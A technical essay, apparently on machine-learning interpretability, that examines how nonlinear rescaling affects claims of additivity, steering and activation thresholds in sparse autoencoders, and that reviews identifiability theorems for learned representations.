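Re-expressing the outcome can create or remove an interaction, but re-expressing the latents can't. Take four rectangular trays with lengths of 1 or 2 and widths of 1 or 3. Their areas are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the interaction is 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. Relabelling the lengths or widths doesn't change this, because the trays still have the same areas. The logarithms of the areas are 0, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.79, and their interaction is zero, since log(z_1z_2) = log z_1 + log z_2 for positive values.

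Anyone who claims that effects are additive must therefore specify the outcome's scale. But some interactions remain under every increasing transformation of the outcome. If greater size raises the price of bright plates but lowers the price of dim ones, no increasing function of price can make the effects additive, because additive effects require size to have an effect of the same sign at every brightness.

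The logarithm plays this role in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025). Let M(i, j) be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, divided by what it would be if they occurred independently. In the paper's model, each word has a list of binary attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute multiplies M by a factor that depends on its values in the two words. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Word vectors whose dot products match log M are then affine functions of the attributes, and analogies hold exactly.

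Vectors built to match M itself satisfy the analogies nearly perfectly only when the attributes have weak effects of similar strength and the vectors have few dimensions. Adding dimensions then makes the analogies worse, because the new dimensions encode products of attributes. On Wikipedia text, Korchinski and colleagues likewise found that vectors based on log M completed more analogies than those based on M.

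Probabilities cause the same difficulty. Suppose two interventions each add 2 to the log odds of some behaviour, and together they add 4. If the log odds start at −4, either intervention alone raises the probability from 2% to 12%, and both together raise it to 50%. Each adds 10 percentage points alone, but together they add 48, which looks like strong synergy. If the log odds start at 0, each adds 38 points alone and together they again add 48, which looks like interference.

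Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found effects of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model up to 128 examples of answers that matched a persona, such as a narcissistic one, and steered it towards that persona. They modelled the log odds of a matching answer as the sum of a term for the examples and a term for the steering. For steering strengths not used in the fit, the predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with Llama's across five personas.

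The term for the examples grows as the number of examples raised to a power below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. The effects of the two interventions on the log odds add together, but the log odds are not linear in the number of examples. On the probability scale, the same interventions produce S-shaped curves and sudden jumps.

### Additive decoders

Additivity can also serve as an assumption that helps to identify latents. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, study data of the form

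x = Σ_B f_B(z_B),

where the latents fall into separate blocks and each function f_B depends on only one of them. An image of two balls moving over a plain background fits this form if each ball contributes its own picture and the image is their sum. When each ball moves only up and down, each block contains a single latent, the ball's height.

In this single-latent case, the theorem has these assumptions:

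- The true and learned decoders are both additive, smooth and invertible with smooth inverses, and the encoder is continuous.
- The learned model has the right number of latents and reconstructs the training data perfectly.
- At every point, the first and second derivatives of the n functions f_i form 2n linearly independent vectors, so there must be at least 2n pixels.
- The training values of the latents form a connected region, and no f_i gives the same picture for two values of its latent.

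The latents can depend on one another, and each is identified up to order and an invertible elementwise map. Larger blocks are separated from each other, but the latents within a block may remain mixed.

The proof follows the one for the plates and their workshops, but uses the derivatives of the functions f_i instead of those of the log densities. The mixed derivatives are now zero because the learned decoder is a sum, and each pixel, rather than each workshop, gives one equation.

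A linear decoder fails the condition on derivatives because its second derivatives are all zero. If x = Az, then x = (AV)(V⁻¹z) for any invertible matrix V, and both versions are additive. Sparse autoencoders have linear decoders, so the theorem does not apply to them, and separating their features requires other assumptions, such as sparsity.

Additive decoders can also generate combinations that never occurred in training. Under the theorem, the learned function for each ball matches the true one up to a constant,

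f̂_j(ẑ_j) = f_i(v_i(ẑ_j)) + c_j,

where v_i turns the recovered height back into the true one and the constants c_j add up to zero. Each learned function therefore draws its ball correctly at every height that ball reached in training, and adding the two pictures gives the right image for any pair of these heights. This works even though the scale of each height is unknown.

To test this, Lachapelle and colleagues excluded every image with both balls in the upper half from the training data. An additive decoder could still produce such images, but a non-additive one could not. They also measured the rank correlation between true and recovered heights, which suits latents identified only up to elementwise maps. On the held-out images, the average correlation was 0.90 for the additive decoder and 0.74 for the non-additive one.

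The guarantee covers new combinations of values seen in training, but not new values, such as a height that a ball never reached. Some new combinations may also be impossible in reality. When one ball hides part of another, the image is no longer a sum, and the decoders used in practice to separate objects usually handle this with masks that make them non-additive. If the image is a known invertible function of a sum, such as its exponential, one can undo that function first. The theorem does not cover images that are an unknown function of the sum.

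### Steering two features at once

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) test additive steering most directly, in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar and labelled each for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (negative, neutral or positive) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also make two values, such as science and positive sentiment, occur together more often. They then trained linear probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

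Before steering anything, they scored the features by how well they predicted the labels. The autoencoder features scored high on three measures:

- disentanglement, which is high if each feature helps to predict only one concept;
- informativeness, which is high if the features together allow accurate prediction;
- explicitness, which is high if a simple predictor is enough.

They scored low on completeness, which is high when a single feature is enough to predict each concept. Predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten features. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering to be selective, and thought the most likely failure would be too weak an effect on the intended concept.

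They took the feature that correlated best with each concept value, set it to five times its maximum activation, and used probes on the model's final layer to measure the change in the log odds of every value. A feature's selectivity is the size of its effect on its own value divided by the total size of its effects on the values of other concepts. The average ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the two models, three kinds of autoencoder and two levels of correlation between concepts. Even at the highest average, the unintended effects together exceeded the intended one, although some individual features scored higher, up to 1.29.

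These scores can make side effects seem larger than they are. For example, if a sentiment feature changes the log odds of its own value by 1 and those of all eight values of other concepts by 0.4 each, its selectivity is only 0.31. The choice of features may also matter, since Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that most features that detect a concept in the input are different from those that control it in the output.

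They then steered pairs of features at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation. They predicted the joint effect on the log odds by adding the two separate effects, and compared this prediction with the measured effect of steering both features together. R² was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every autoencoder and both models, even when the concepts were highly correlated in the training data.

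This near-perfect additivity is compatible with low selectivity. Suppose feature A adds 2 to the log odds of science and 1.5 to those of positive sentiment, while feature B adds 0.5 and 3. Steering both adds 2.5 and 4.5, the sums of the separate effects, even though each feature changes the log odds of both concepts. Additivity means only that B's effect is the same whether or not A is active, so B can still affect any number of concepts.

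If the log odds are a linear function w·a + c of the activations a, adding any two vectors u and v changes them by w·u + w·v, so two random vectors would pass the additivity test as well as two meaningful features. Part of this linearity is built into the experiment, because each transformer layer adds its output to the activations it receives. Part of any added vector therefore reaches the final layer directly, where the probe's scores are linear in the activations. Steering with pairs of random directions would show how much of the additivity is specific to the features. A high R² is also easier to reach when the steering strengths, and therefore the effects, vary widely.

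Mueller and colleagues chose log odds because these are more likely to add than probabilities near 0 or 1. Their result supports additivity across features on the log-odds scale. Because all four of their concepts are categorical, they did not test whether equal steps in a feature correspond to equal steps in a graded latent. They suggest extending the tests to continuous concepts.

### Representations that use magnitude

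Scaling a feature's vector can change which feature it represents. Csordás, Manning and colleagues found this in small gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one token at a time and update a single state vector (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). They trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks used one direction for each token and encoded the token's position in the vector's length.

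For example, let token A be (1, 0) and token B be (0, 1), and let the three positions have scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A becomes (1.01, 0.1). The network outputs A, which has the largest component, and subtracts (1, 0), leaving (0.01, 0.1). B is now the largest, and removing it leaves the final A. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to remove each layer to read the next. Multiplying A's vector by 0.1 moves A from the first position to the second instead of making it weaker.

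They tested this by editing the state and checking whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. In two of the tests, they looked for separate linear subspaces that they could swap between sequences. In the third, they added the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the position.

| Edit | 64 units | 128 units | 512 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a subspace for each position | 0% | 1% | 91% | 100% |
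| Swap a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Add a scaled difference of token vectors | 87% | 89% | 95% | 94% |

The scaled edit also works in large networks that have separate subspaces, so its success alone does not establish an onion representation. The stronger evidence is that the other edits fail in small networks. The search method probably did not cause this failure, because it found subspaces in equally small networks trained without feeding each output back in as the next input.

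The onion representation is still additive, because the state is roughly a sum of one scaled token vector per position. However, the scale of a token vector does not represent intensity, and the positions do not have separate subspaces. In Zhang and McCoy's account, each token contributes the product of a token vector and a position vector, and a linear readout can separate the positions if the position vectors are linearly independent. In the example above, the position vectors are the single numbers 1, 0.1 and 0.01, so no two of them are linearly independent.

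Csordás and colleagues present the result as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode every concept as a direction. They note that it appeared only in small GRUs, that the method suits tasks that require reading a sequence in order, and that they did not test transformers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites the onion result as evidence from small language models as well as recurrent networks, which goes beyond the experiments. It concludes that the strong hypothesis is almost certainly false for transformers, but that linear directions can approximate some features and these often scale monotonically over a useful range.

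The survey of the hypothesis also lists circular representations of weekdays and spiral representations of numbers as counterexamples. These are less of a problem for addition. Olah argues that a feature with several dimensions can still be linear if it adds to other features and scales with intensity. However, if the seven weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle, no single offset moves every day to the next, because the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday point 51 degrees apart. Replacing Monday with Tuesday still requires the same offset in different contexts, provided the context adds a separate term.

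Tentative evidence suggests that length also carries information in transformers. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) proposes that, in models with standard layer normalisation, direction mainly determines which tokens attend to which, while length encodes information such as a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. The paper presents this as a working hypothesis that may not hold for models with other kinds of normalisation. If it is right, adding a steering vector could disturb grammatical information by changing the length of the activations, even when the vector's direction is unrelated to grammar.

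## Claims that a feature is active above a threshold

Calling a feature active on an input usually means that its value exceeds some cutoff t. As with linear probes, a cutoff on a single latent remains a cutoff after a continuous elementwise map. When h_i increases,

{x : z_i > t} = {x : ẑ_i > h_i(t)},

and when h_i decreases, the group above the cutoff becomes {x : ẑ_i < h_i(t)}. The partition survives, but the number that marks it does not. Someone who applies a size cutoff of 2 to log size selects only plates larger than e², or about 7.4.

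A cutoff selects the same inputs on every increasing scale if the rule for choosing it uses only their order. Examples are "the top 10% of this workshop's plates" and "at least as large as this plate". If the rule averages values, the cutoff depends on the scale. Suppose the largest plate that people label small has size 2 and the smallest one they label large has size 4. The midpoint of their sizes is 3, but the midpoint of their logarithms corresponds to a size of 2.83, so a plate of size 2.9 is small by the first cutoff and large by the second. Putting the cutoff at the smallest plate labelled large avoids this. Labelled examples also show whether the coordinate increases or decreases with size, which can't be determined from ranks alone.

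### Fractions of the maximum

Researchers often set the cutoff at a fraction of the feature's maximum. For example, if z is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a cutoff at half the maximum makes the feature active when z is above 0.5.

| Recovered latent | Maximum | Cutoff | Inputs above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3z | 3 | 1.5 | 50% |
| z³ | 1 | 0.5 | 21% |
| √z | 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
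| z + 1 | 2 | 1 | 100% |

The cube of z exceeds 0.5 only when z is above 0.79, while the square root exceeds 0.5 whenever z is above 0.25. As with steering strengths, dividing by the maximum corrects for an unknown scale factor but not for a nonlinearity or an added constant.

Activation thresholds can affect what people conclude a feature represents. EleutherAI, a research group that uses language models to describe features, optionally highlights tokens whose activation exceeds a chosen fraction of the maximum in each example. A nonlinear rescaling of the activations could change which tokens are highlighted, and might therefore change the description.

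Evenly spaced ranges of activation have the same problem. If z is uniform, four equal ranges hold 25% of the inputs each, but after cubing z, the lowest range holds 63% and the highest 9%. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that Anthropic samples its examples from such ranges instead of from deciles, and suggests stating what share of activations each range contains, which would let a reader convert the ranges into ranks. *How Many Features are Active at Once?* judges that one can trust features only above an activation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. Stating the share of activations above that threshold would help in the same way, because the share does not depend on the scale.

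### What zero means in a sparse autoencoder

Work on sparse autoencoders, such as Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, usually counts a feature as active when its entry in the code is nonzero. The number of nonzero entries, called L0, stays the same under any invertible elementwise map that sends zero to zero, but a shift can change it. For example, adding 1 to every entry of the code (0, 0, 3) gives (1, 1, 4), which raises L0 from 1 to 3. Counting active features therefore assumes that each elementwise map h_i satisfies h_i(0) = 0, which an elementwise identification theorem does not guarantee.

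Some sparsity penalties depend on the scale of the activations as well as their zero. The L1 penalty, for example, is the sum of the activations. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, point out that one can shrink this penalty at will by scaling down the encoder and scaling up the decoder, without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder direction d_i at 1. They can instead penalise f_i·‖d_i‖, where f_i is the feature's activation. This product is the length of the feature's contribution to the reconstruction, so rescaling does not change it.

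The encoder's activation function determines which scores give an activation of zero. With ReLU, a feature is active when its score, u = w·a + b, is above zero, so the bias b sets the threshold. Suppose the scores run from −0.5 to 1 on inputs without a concept and from 3 to 5 on inputs with it. The feature is then active on some inputs without the concept. Lowering b by 1 removes these false positives, but it also reduces the activations on inputs with the concept to between 2 and 4, which makes the reconstruction worse.

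Rajamanoharan and colleagues use JumpReLU, which separates the two decisions. It outputs u when u exceeds a threshold θ and zero otherwise. Setting θ = 1 removes all the false positives and leaves the values from 3 to 5 unchanged. Training adjusts a separate θ for each feature along with the other parameters. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses this design, as does *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

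Let λ be the price that the training objective puts on each active feature. From the derivative that Rajamanoharan and colleagues give, a threshold at which some scores fall stops moving when

E[error saved by keeping feature i | u_i = θ_i] = λ.

In the simplest case, the decoder reconstructs the activations perfectly with the feature included, and d_i has length 1. Dropping the feature at score θ_i then adds θ_i² to the squared error, so θ_i = √λ, and quadrupling the penalty λ doubles the threshold. Above the threshold, including the feature reduces the error by more than the penalty, but this need not be where the concept starts to be present.

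A zero therefore means that the autoencoder does not use the feature to reconstruct this input, but the concept may still be present. For example, an email could be slightly formal with a score just below θ, or another feature could represent its formality.

The number of active features also depends on the autoencoder's setup. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) compares autoencoders with 24,576 features each. They had 531 nonzero features with ReLU, 729 to 831 with versions of JumpReLU, and 190 to 760 with TopK, which limits the number directly.

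A poor choice of the average number of active features can make an autoencoder mix features together, as well as move a cutoff. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 features, with an average of 11 active at a time. An autoencoder limited to an average of 5 active features had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true features under the same limit had an error of 4.88. The first had a lower error because it mixed correlated features. Its coordinates no longer correspond to single latents, so no cutoff can recover the right partition.

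Zero means "off" in these data, because each feature is either off or on before it receives a strength. Concepts in a language model may have no such off state. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a suitable L0 for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b by measuring how similar the decoder directions were to each other. This suggested about 200 active features, which was also where small sets of features best predicted labelled properties. These results are useful evidence about which autoencoder to train, but they do not show that a concept is absent when its feature is zero.

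In the neurons of many recent language models, zero marks a change of sign instead. *GLUScope* (2026) examines neurons that multiply a gate by an input, each of which can be positive or negative. The four sign combinations sometimes have quite different functions, so looking only at positive activations misses some of what a neuron does.

### Activity that depends on other features

TopK autoencoders keep the k features with the highest scores and set the rest to zero. Suppose k = 2 and three features score 5, 3.1 and 3.0. The third is inactive, but if the second drops to 2.9, the third becomes active with no change in its own score. Whether a feature is active therefore depends on the other features' scores, so the rule for transferring a cutoff on a single latent does not apply. Even applying an increasing function to one feature's scores can change which other features are active.

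*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. For rare features of GPT-2, active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, raising k from 32 to 128 reduced this rate from 0.65 to 0.50, even though reconstructions became more accurate. Features just above the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, and those farthest above it 0.6% of the time. This strong dependence on distance from the cutoff suggests that many features switch off because of small changes in the ranking, so a feature switching off is weak evidence that the meaning has changed. Some rare features may also represent particular wording, which a paraphrase should remove.

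### Equal cutoffs on different features

Cutoffs of 3 on a formality feature and on a feature for mentions of France have no common unit. If both decoder directions have length 1, the two features contribute vectors of equal length to the reconstruction at their cutoffs. Equal length doesn't mean that an email expresses both concepts to the same degree, or that the two vectors affect the network's output equally.

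*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) looks for features that store a fact by applying a single cutoff, a set fraction of the highest activation of any feature in any layer. Suppose the fraction is one half, the highest activation is 4, and another feature passes with an activation of 3. Dividing that feature's activation by 3 and tripling its decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but its activation is now 1, so it fails. Requiring decoder directions to have unit length rules out this change, though activations in different layers may still differ in overall size.

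Their main result is less fragile than the selection rule. Setting the selected features of one type to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times as much as for similarly selected neurons. This result concerns a definite set of features, however their strengths are labelled, but it does not show that the set contains every feature on which the fact is "active".

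Pooling the features before computing a rank doesn't make them comparable either. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) measures how often each feature exceeds the median of all positive activations in its autoencoder. If one feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3 and another takes 10, 20 and 30, the pooled median is 6.5, so the first feature never exceeds it and the second always does. Dividing the second feature's values by 10 lowers the median to 2, and each feature then exceeds it once. A separate percentile for each feature would be unaffected by this rescaling, but it would fix in advance how often every feature counts as active.

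Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see a related problem in autoencoders that use one threshold for all features after training. They suspect that this threshold can be too low for some features and too high for others, and that this is partly why JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each feature, does better when many features are active.

One can also compare features without a threshold, by measuring how well each one separates inputs with a concept from inputs without it. Chen and colleagues report a Cohen's d above 0.8 for such a comparison, but Cohen's d uses means and standard deviations, so it changes when the feature is rescaled nonlinearly. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, base their score on the Jensen–Shannon measure of difference between two distributions. This measure depends only on how probable each value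 is under the two distributions, so it stays the same under any invertible map of the feature. Estimates of it that sort the values into equal-width bins may still change.

### Cutoffs that come from the data

The cutoffs so far have required latents already identified up to elementwise maps. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) shows that certain cutoffs can be recovered without this. Its result allows f to be any smooth invertible function with a smooth inverse, uses no auxiliary variable, and lets the latents depend on one another, but it recovers only which range each latent falls in.

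To quantize a latent is to replace its value by the number of cutoffs it has reached. In their example, z lies between 0 and 4 and the cutoffs are 0.5 and 2.0:

- level 0 for 0 ≤ z < 0.5;
- level 1 for 0.5 ≤ z < 2;
- level 2 for 2 ≤ z ≤ 4.

If the recovered latent is z³, cutoffs of 0.125 and 8 give the same levels as cutoffs of 0.5 and 2 on z. If it is 4 − z, the cutoffs become 3.5 and 2, and the original level is the number of cutoffs at or above the recovered value. By the theorem, such cutoffs can be identified from sudden jumps in the probability density.

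Suppose a popular kiln cannot hold plates larger than size 2, so the density of plates drops sharply at that size. This discontinuity is independent if it occurs at size 2 for every brightness. The height of the drop may vary with brightness, and size and brightness may be correlated. The theorem requires at least one independent discontinuity for each latent.

**Survival under smooth maps.** When h turns the true latents into the recovered ones, the density becomes

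p_ẑ(ẑ) = p_z(h⁻¹(ẑ))·|det J(ẑ)|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of h⁻¹. The determinant measures how much h⁻¹ stretches space, and it is continuous and never zero. It therefore multiplies the density on both sides of a jump by the same factor. If the density falls from 0.4 to 0.1 at size 2, cubing the sizes divides both numbers by 12, and the density at the new cutoff of 8 still falls to a quarter. A smooth map cannot create a jump either, since its smooth inverse would then have to erase one.

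On a plot of size against brightness, the jumps form vertical and horizontal lines. All the jumps inside the region where plates occur must lie on these lines, and that region must be connected. One vertical line must cross every horizontal line, and one horizontal line must cross every vertical line, though the other lines need not all cross each other. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call such a pair, with one line for each latent, a backbone.

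**Recovery of the cells.** An encoder meets the theorem's condition if it is smooth and invertible and the jumps in its recovered density also form a grid parallel to the axes. The composite map h then carries one grid onto the other, and the proof reconstructs the grid in three steps:

1. Each line goes to exactly one whole line. A smooth map sends a straight line to a smooth curve, which cannot turn a corner from a vertical grid line onto a horizontal one.
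2. All the size lines go to lines of the same recovered coordinate. The backbone lines meet at a point, so their images belong to different coordinates. Every other size line crosses the brightness line of the backbone, so its image cannot be parallel to the image of that line.
3. The lines keep their order or reverse it. The plates below size 0.5 are a subset of those below size 2, and h preserves this nesting.

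Each cell of the true grid therefore corresponds to one cell of the recovered grid, up to the order of the latents and the direction of each axis.

Inside a cell, h can still mix the latents. For example, it could rotate points around the cell's centre by an angle that shrinks smoothly to zero towards the edges. The theorem can therefore support the claim that a plate is larger than 2, but not that it is larger than 1 if there is no jump at 1. Sizes 0.6 and 1.9 share a level, and the recovered coordinate may rank them either way. Elementwise identification with continuous maps is more precise because it would preserve their order up to reversal, but it needs other assumptions.

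Knowing the whole density does not make up for a lack of jumps. When a density is smooth, one can move points along curves of equal density without changing the density anywhere. The rotation of independent Gaussian latents is an example, and it moves some large plates to the side where the small ones were. A jump prevents this, because a smooth map has to carry jumps to jumps.

### A method based on cliffs

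Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested their original training criterion only on linear mixtures. Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*, extend the approach to nonlinear ones with a method called Cliff. It estimates the density of the recovered latents by placing a small Gaussian bump on each data point, which turns jumps into steep slopes, or cliffs. The training loss has three terms:

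- one that rewards each coordinate for concentrating the steep parts of its density in a few places;
- one that rewards pairs of coordinates when the cliffs along one stay in the same places whatever the value of the other;
- one that keeps each coordinate spread out, since otherwise all its values could collapse to a point.

The table compares Cliff with other methods on a scale from 0 to 100. IOSS and HFS both encourage the range of each coordinate to be independent of the other coordinates. A β-VAE is a standard generative model with a stronger penalty on its latents.

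| Data | Score | Cliff | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two latents, nonlinear mixing | Correlation with true latents | 94.1 | IOSS 91.6 |
| Images of two balls | Rank correlation with true positions | 71.1 | IOSS 60.5, additive decoder 37.8 |
| Shapes3D, images of objects in a room | Disentanglement | 80.3 | HFS 70.6, β-VAE 69.7 |

In the first two datasets, the researchers built the jumps into the latents. The additive decoder did poorly on the balls because they sometimes overlap. Cliff's lead over the next-best method on each image dataset is less than two standard errors, so these results are encouraging but not decisive. The scores also do not directly measure whether inputs land in the right cells, which is what the theorem guarantees.

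Shapes3D is a weaker test of the theory. Most of its latents take evenly spaced values, and Barin Pacela and colleagues rely on the smoothing to produce suitable cliffs from them. They also chose the training settings by the disentanglement score, which requires knowing the true latents. Cliff may be useful in such cases, but its success does not show that the latents have natural jumps.

### When real concepts have jumps

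Physical constraints can produce sharp changes in density. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of people and objects, which mostly stand or lie and seldom tilt at 45 degrees, whatever the background. In plots of two variables, they also found steep, axis-aligned changes in density for planet radius and stellar magnitude in a NASA catalogue, and for elbow and shoulder angles in motion-capture data. These plots make the assumption more plausible, but they use variables that were already measured and named, so they do not show that an encoder could find the variables from raw data.

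Rules made by people, such as a legal age limit or a maximum message length, are another likely source of jumps in the data. The jump would have to be in the same place for all values of the other latents, so an age limit that differs between countries would not qualify if country were also a latent. For concepts such as formality or sentiment, there is no obvious reason to expect a jump. A finite sample cannot settle whether a jump exists, because any estimate of the density will be smooth. A steep slope is not enough for the theorem, because a smooth map can make a steep slope gentle or a gentle slope steep.

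Sparse features do not fit the theorem either, even though their distributions have a break at zero. A feature that is exactly zero on most inputs is not a continuous latent with a density. ReLU and JumpReLU are also not invertible, so they can create a break that the latent does not have. If a JumpReLU feature has no values between 0 and its threshold θ = 1, the gap comes from the threshold and would appear even if the concept varied smoothly across it.

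## Results that identify representations up to a linear map

Elementwise theorems separate the latents but leave the scale of each one unknown. Other theorems cover networks that predict a label or the next token. They show that if two such networks make the same predictions, then under certain conditions a fixed matrix turns one network's representation into the other's. Equal steps in one representation therefore correspond to equal steps in the other, but a single coordinate may mix many latents.

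### From equal predictions to a linear map

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models of the form

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_s exp(f(x)·g(s)).

Here f maps an input x to a vector of M numbers, and g maps each possible output y to a vector of the same length. In a language model, x is the preceding text, f(x) is the activation vector just before the output layer, and g(y) is the output layer's vector for token y. Image classifiers, BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 all have this form.

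Suppose a second model (f′, g′) gives the same probabilities for every input. Take two outputs a and b and divide their probabilities. The denominators cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = log[p(a | x)/p(b | x)] = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x).

Now repeat this for M pairs of outputs, and let the M difference vectors be the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. The M equations become

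Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).

If both matrices are invertible, then f′(x) = A·f(x) with A = (L·L′⁻¹)ᵀ, and A is the same for every input.

The linear readout rules out nonlinear differences between the two models' representations. Suppose the second model stored the cube of the first coordinate of f(x). To give the same probabilities, its output layer would have to take a cube root, but it can only take a dot product with the fixed vector g′(y). The argument would fail for a network whose final stage was flexible enough to undo the cube.

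The diversity condition requires L and L′ to be invertible. This takes M linearly independent differences, and so at least M + 1 outputs. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, far more than the number of activations in one of its layers. A ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet has too few outputs, because its representation has 2,048 numbers and ImageNet's 1,000 classes give at most 999 independent differences. Roeder and colleagues argue that when there are enough outputs, random initialisation makes exact dependence among the differences practically impossible. If the differences are nearly dependent, inverting L′ can still magnify small discrepancies between the two models' probabilities.

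### When the outputs are not diverse enough

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) drop the diversity condition and let the two models have representations of different dimensions. They project the differences between output vectors onto the span of the vectors f(x), which gives a subspace S. Only the part of f(x) in S affects the predictions. Two models have the same distribution exactly when invertible linear maps relate these parts of their representations and the corresponding parts of their output vectors, and together preserve the dot products. The rest of f(x) can vary between the models, even nonlinearly.

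For example, suppose one network represents a plate of size s as (s, s²), and the second coordinate of every output vector is zero. Sizes 1, 2 and 3 become (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), so the steps between them, (1, 3) and (1, 5), are not parallel. Another network with the same output vectors represents the plates as (s, 0), so both of its steps are (1, 0). The two networks make identical predictions, but their steps match only in the first coordinate, which is the subspace S.

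This characterisation shows which linear properties are shared by every model with a given distribution. Take the claim that g("easy") − g("easiest") is parallel to g("lucky") − g("luckiest"), at least within the part of the output space that affects predictions. Marconato and colleagues show that it holds exactly when

log[p("easiest" | x)/p("easy" | x)] = β·log[p("luckiest" | x)/p("lucky" | x)]

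for some nonzero β and every context x. The condition mentions only probabilities, so either all equivalent models satisfy it or none does.

They prove a similar result for some linear probes. Suppose a text is followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" and, in the directions that matter for the answer tokens, the representation of the text plus question is an affine function of the representation of the text alone. Then a linear probe on the text's representation gives the probability that the model would answer "yes" rather than "no". If the directions involved all lie in the parts that affect predictions, every equivalent model has this property too, so the probe's success depends on the distribution and not on the training run.

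Real models seem to be more regular than the theorem requires. Researchers often find parallel offsets by plotting the leading principal components of whole representations, where large distortions outside S would hide them. Marconato and colleagues infer that these distortions are small in practice, either because diversity holds or because training tends to produce models with small distortions, though their theorem does not establish which.

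### Agreement between models and recovery of latents

The results so far do not involve the latents that generated the data. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, use the term statistical identifiability for agreement between training runs, and structural identifiability for recovery of something in the process that produced the data.

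Models can agree perfectly with one another up to a linear map without recovering the underlying latent up to a linear map. Suppose the log ratios of the output probabilities are linear in the logarithm of a plate's size. Every model that fits these data and meets the diversity condition will represent log size linearly. A researcher could train a hundred such networks, find the same spacing between sizes in each, and still not have a representation that is linear in size.

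Recovery needs an assumption about how the outputs depend on the latents. The most direct one is that the log ratios are linear in the latents themselves:

p(y | z) = exp(w_y·z) / Σ_s exp(w_s·z).

The true distribution now has the same form as a model, with z in place of f(x) and w_y in place of g(y), so the derivation above applies with it as one of the two models and gives f(x) = Az. The assumption also fixes the scale of the latents, since replacing one of them by its cube would make the log ratios nonlinear. Trust in the conclusion should therefore depend on how plausible it is that log probabilities are linear in the latents of interest.

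*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) derives this form from a model of clustered data. The latents z lie on the unit sphere, and each class c has a centre v_c. Within a class, the latents form a round cloud with density proportional to exp(κ·v_c·z), which is tighter when κ is larger. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives p(c | z) proportional to exp(κ·v_c·z). A classifier that reaches the global minimum of the cross-entropy loss then has a representation that is linear in z, if there are enough classes and their centres are spread out.

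Their theory also covers a training method that treats every image as its own class. If the weight vectors of these classes all have length 1, the representation matches the latents up to a rotation or reflection and one scale factor. Such a map preserves angles as well as straight lines.

In simulations, Reizinger and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 samples and measured how well a linear map predicted the true latents from the representation.

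| Setting | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| 5 latents, 100 classes, κ = 10 | 99.8% |
| 20 latents instead of 5 | 82.1% |
| κ = 50 instead of 10 | 65.5% |
| Normal clouds, which violate the assumptions | 99.6% |
| Laplace clouds, which violate the assumptions | 85.4% |

The weakest result comes from a setting that meets the theorem's assumptions, so limited data or imperfect training can matter more than a wrong model of the clusters.

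On benchmark images with known latents, such as an object's position or size, linear predictions from a ResNet-18 had correlations of 0.71 to 0.99 with the true values. Some of these latents were easy to predict, since a linear map from the raw pixels already reached 0.92 for position in one dataset. Most human-labelled factors in ImageNet photographs could also be predicted linearly above chance, but these labels are binary, so they can't be used to test whether a graded latent is distorted nonlinearly.

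### Too few dimensions

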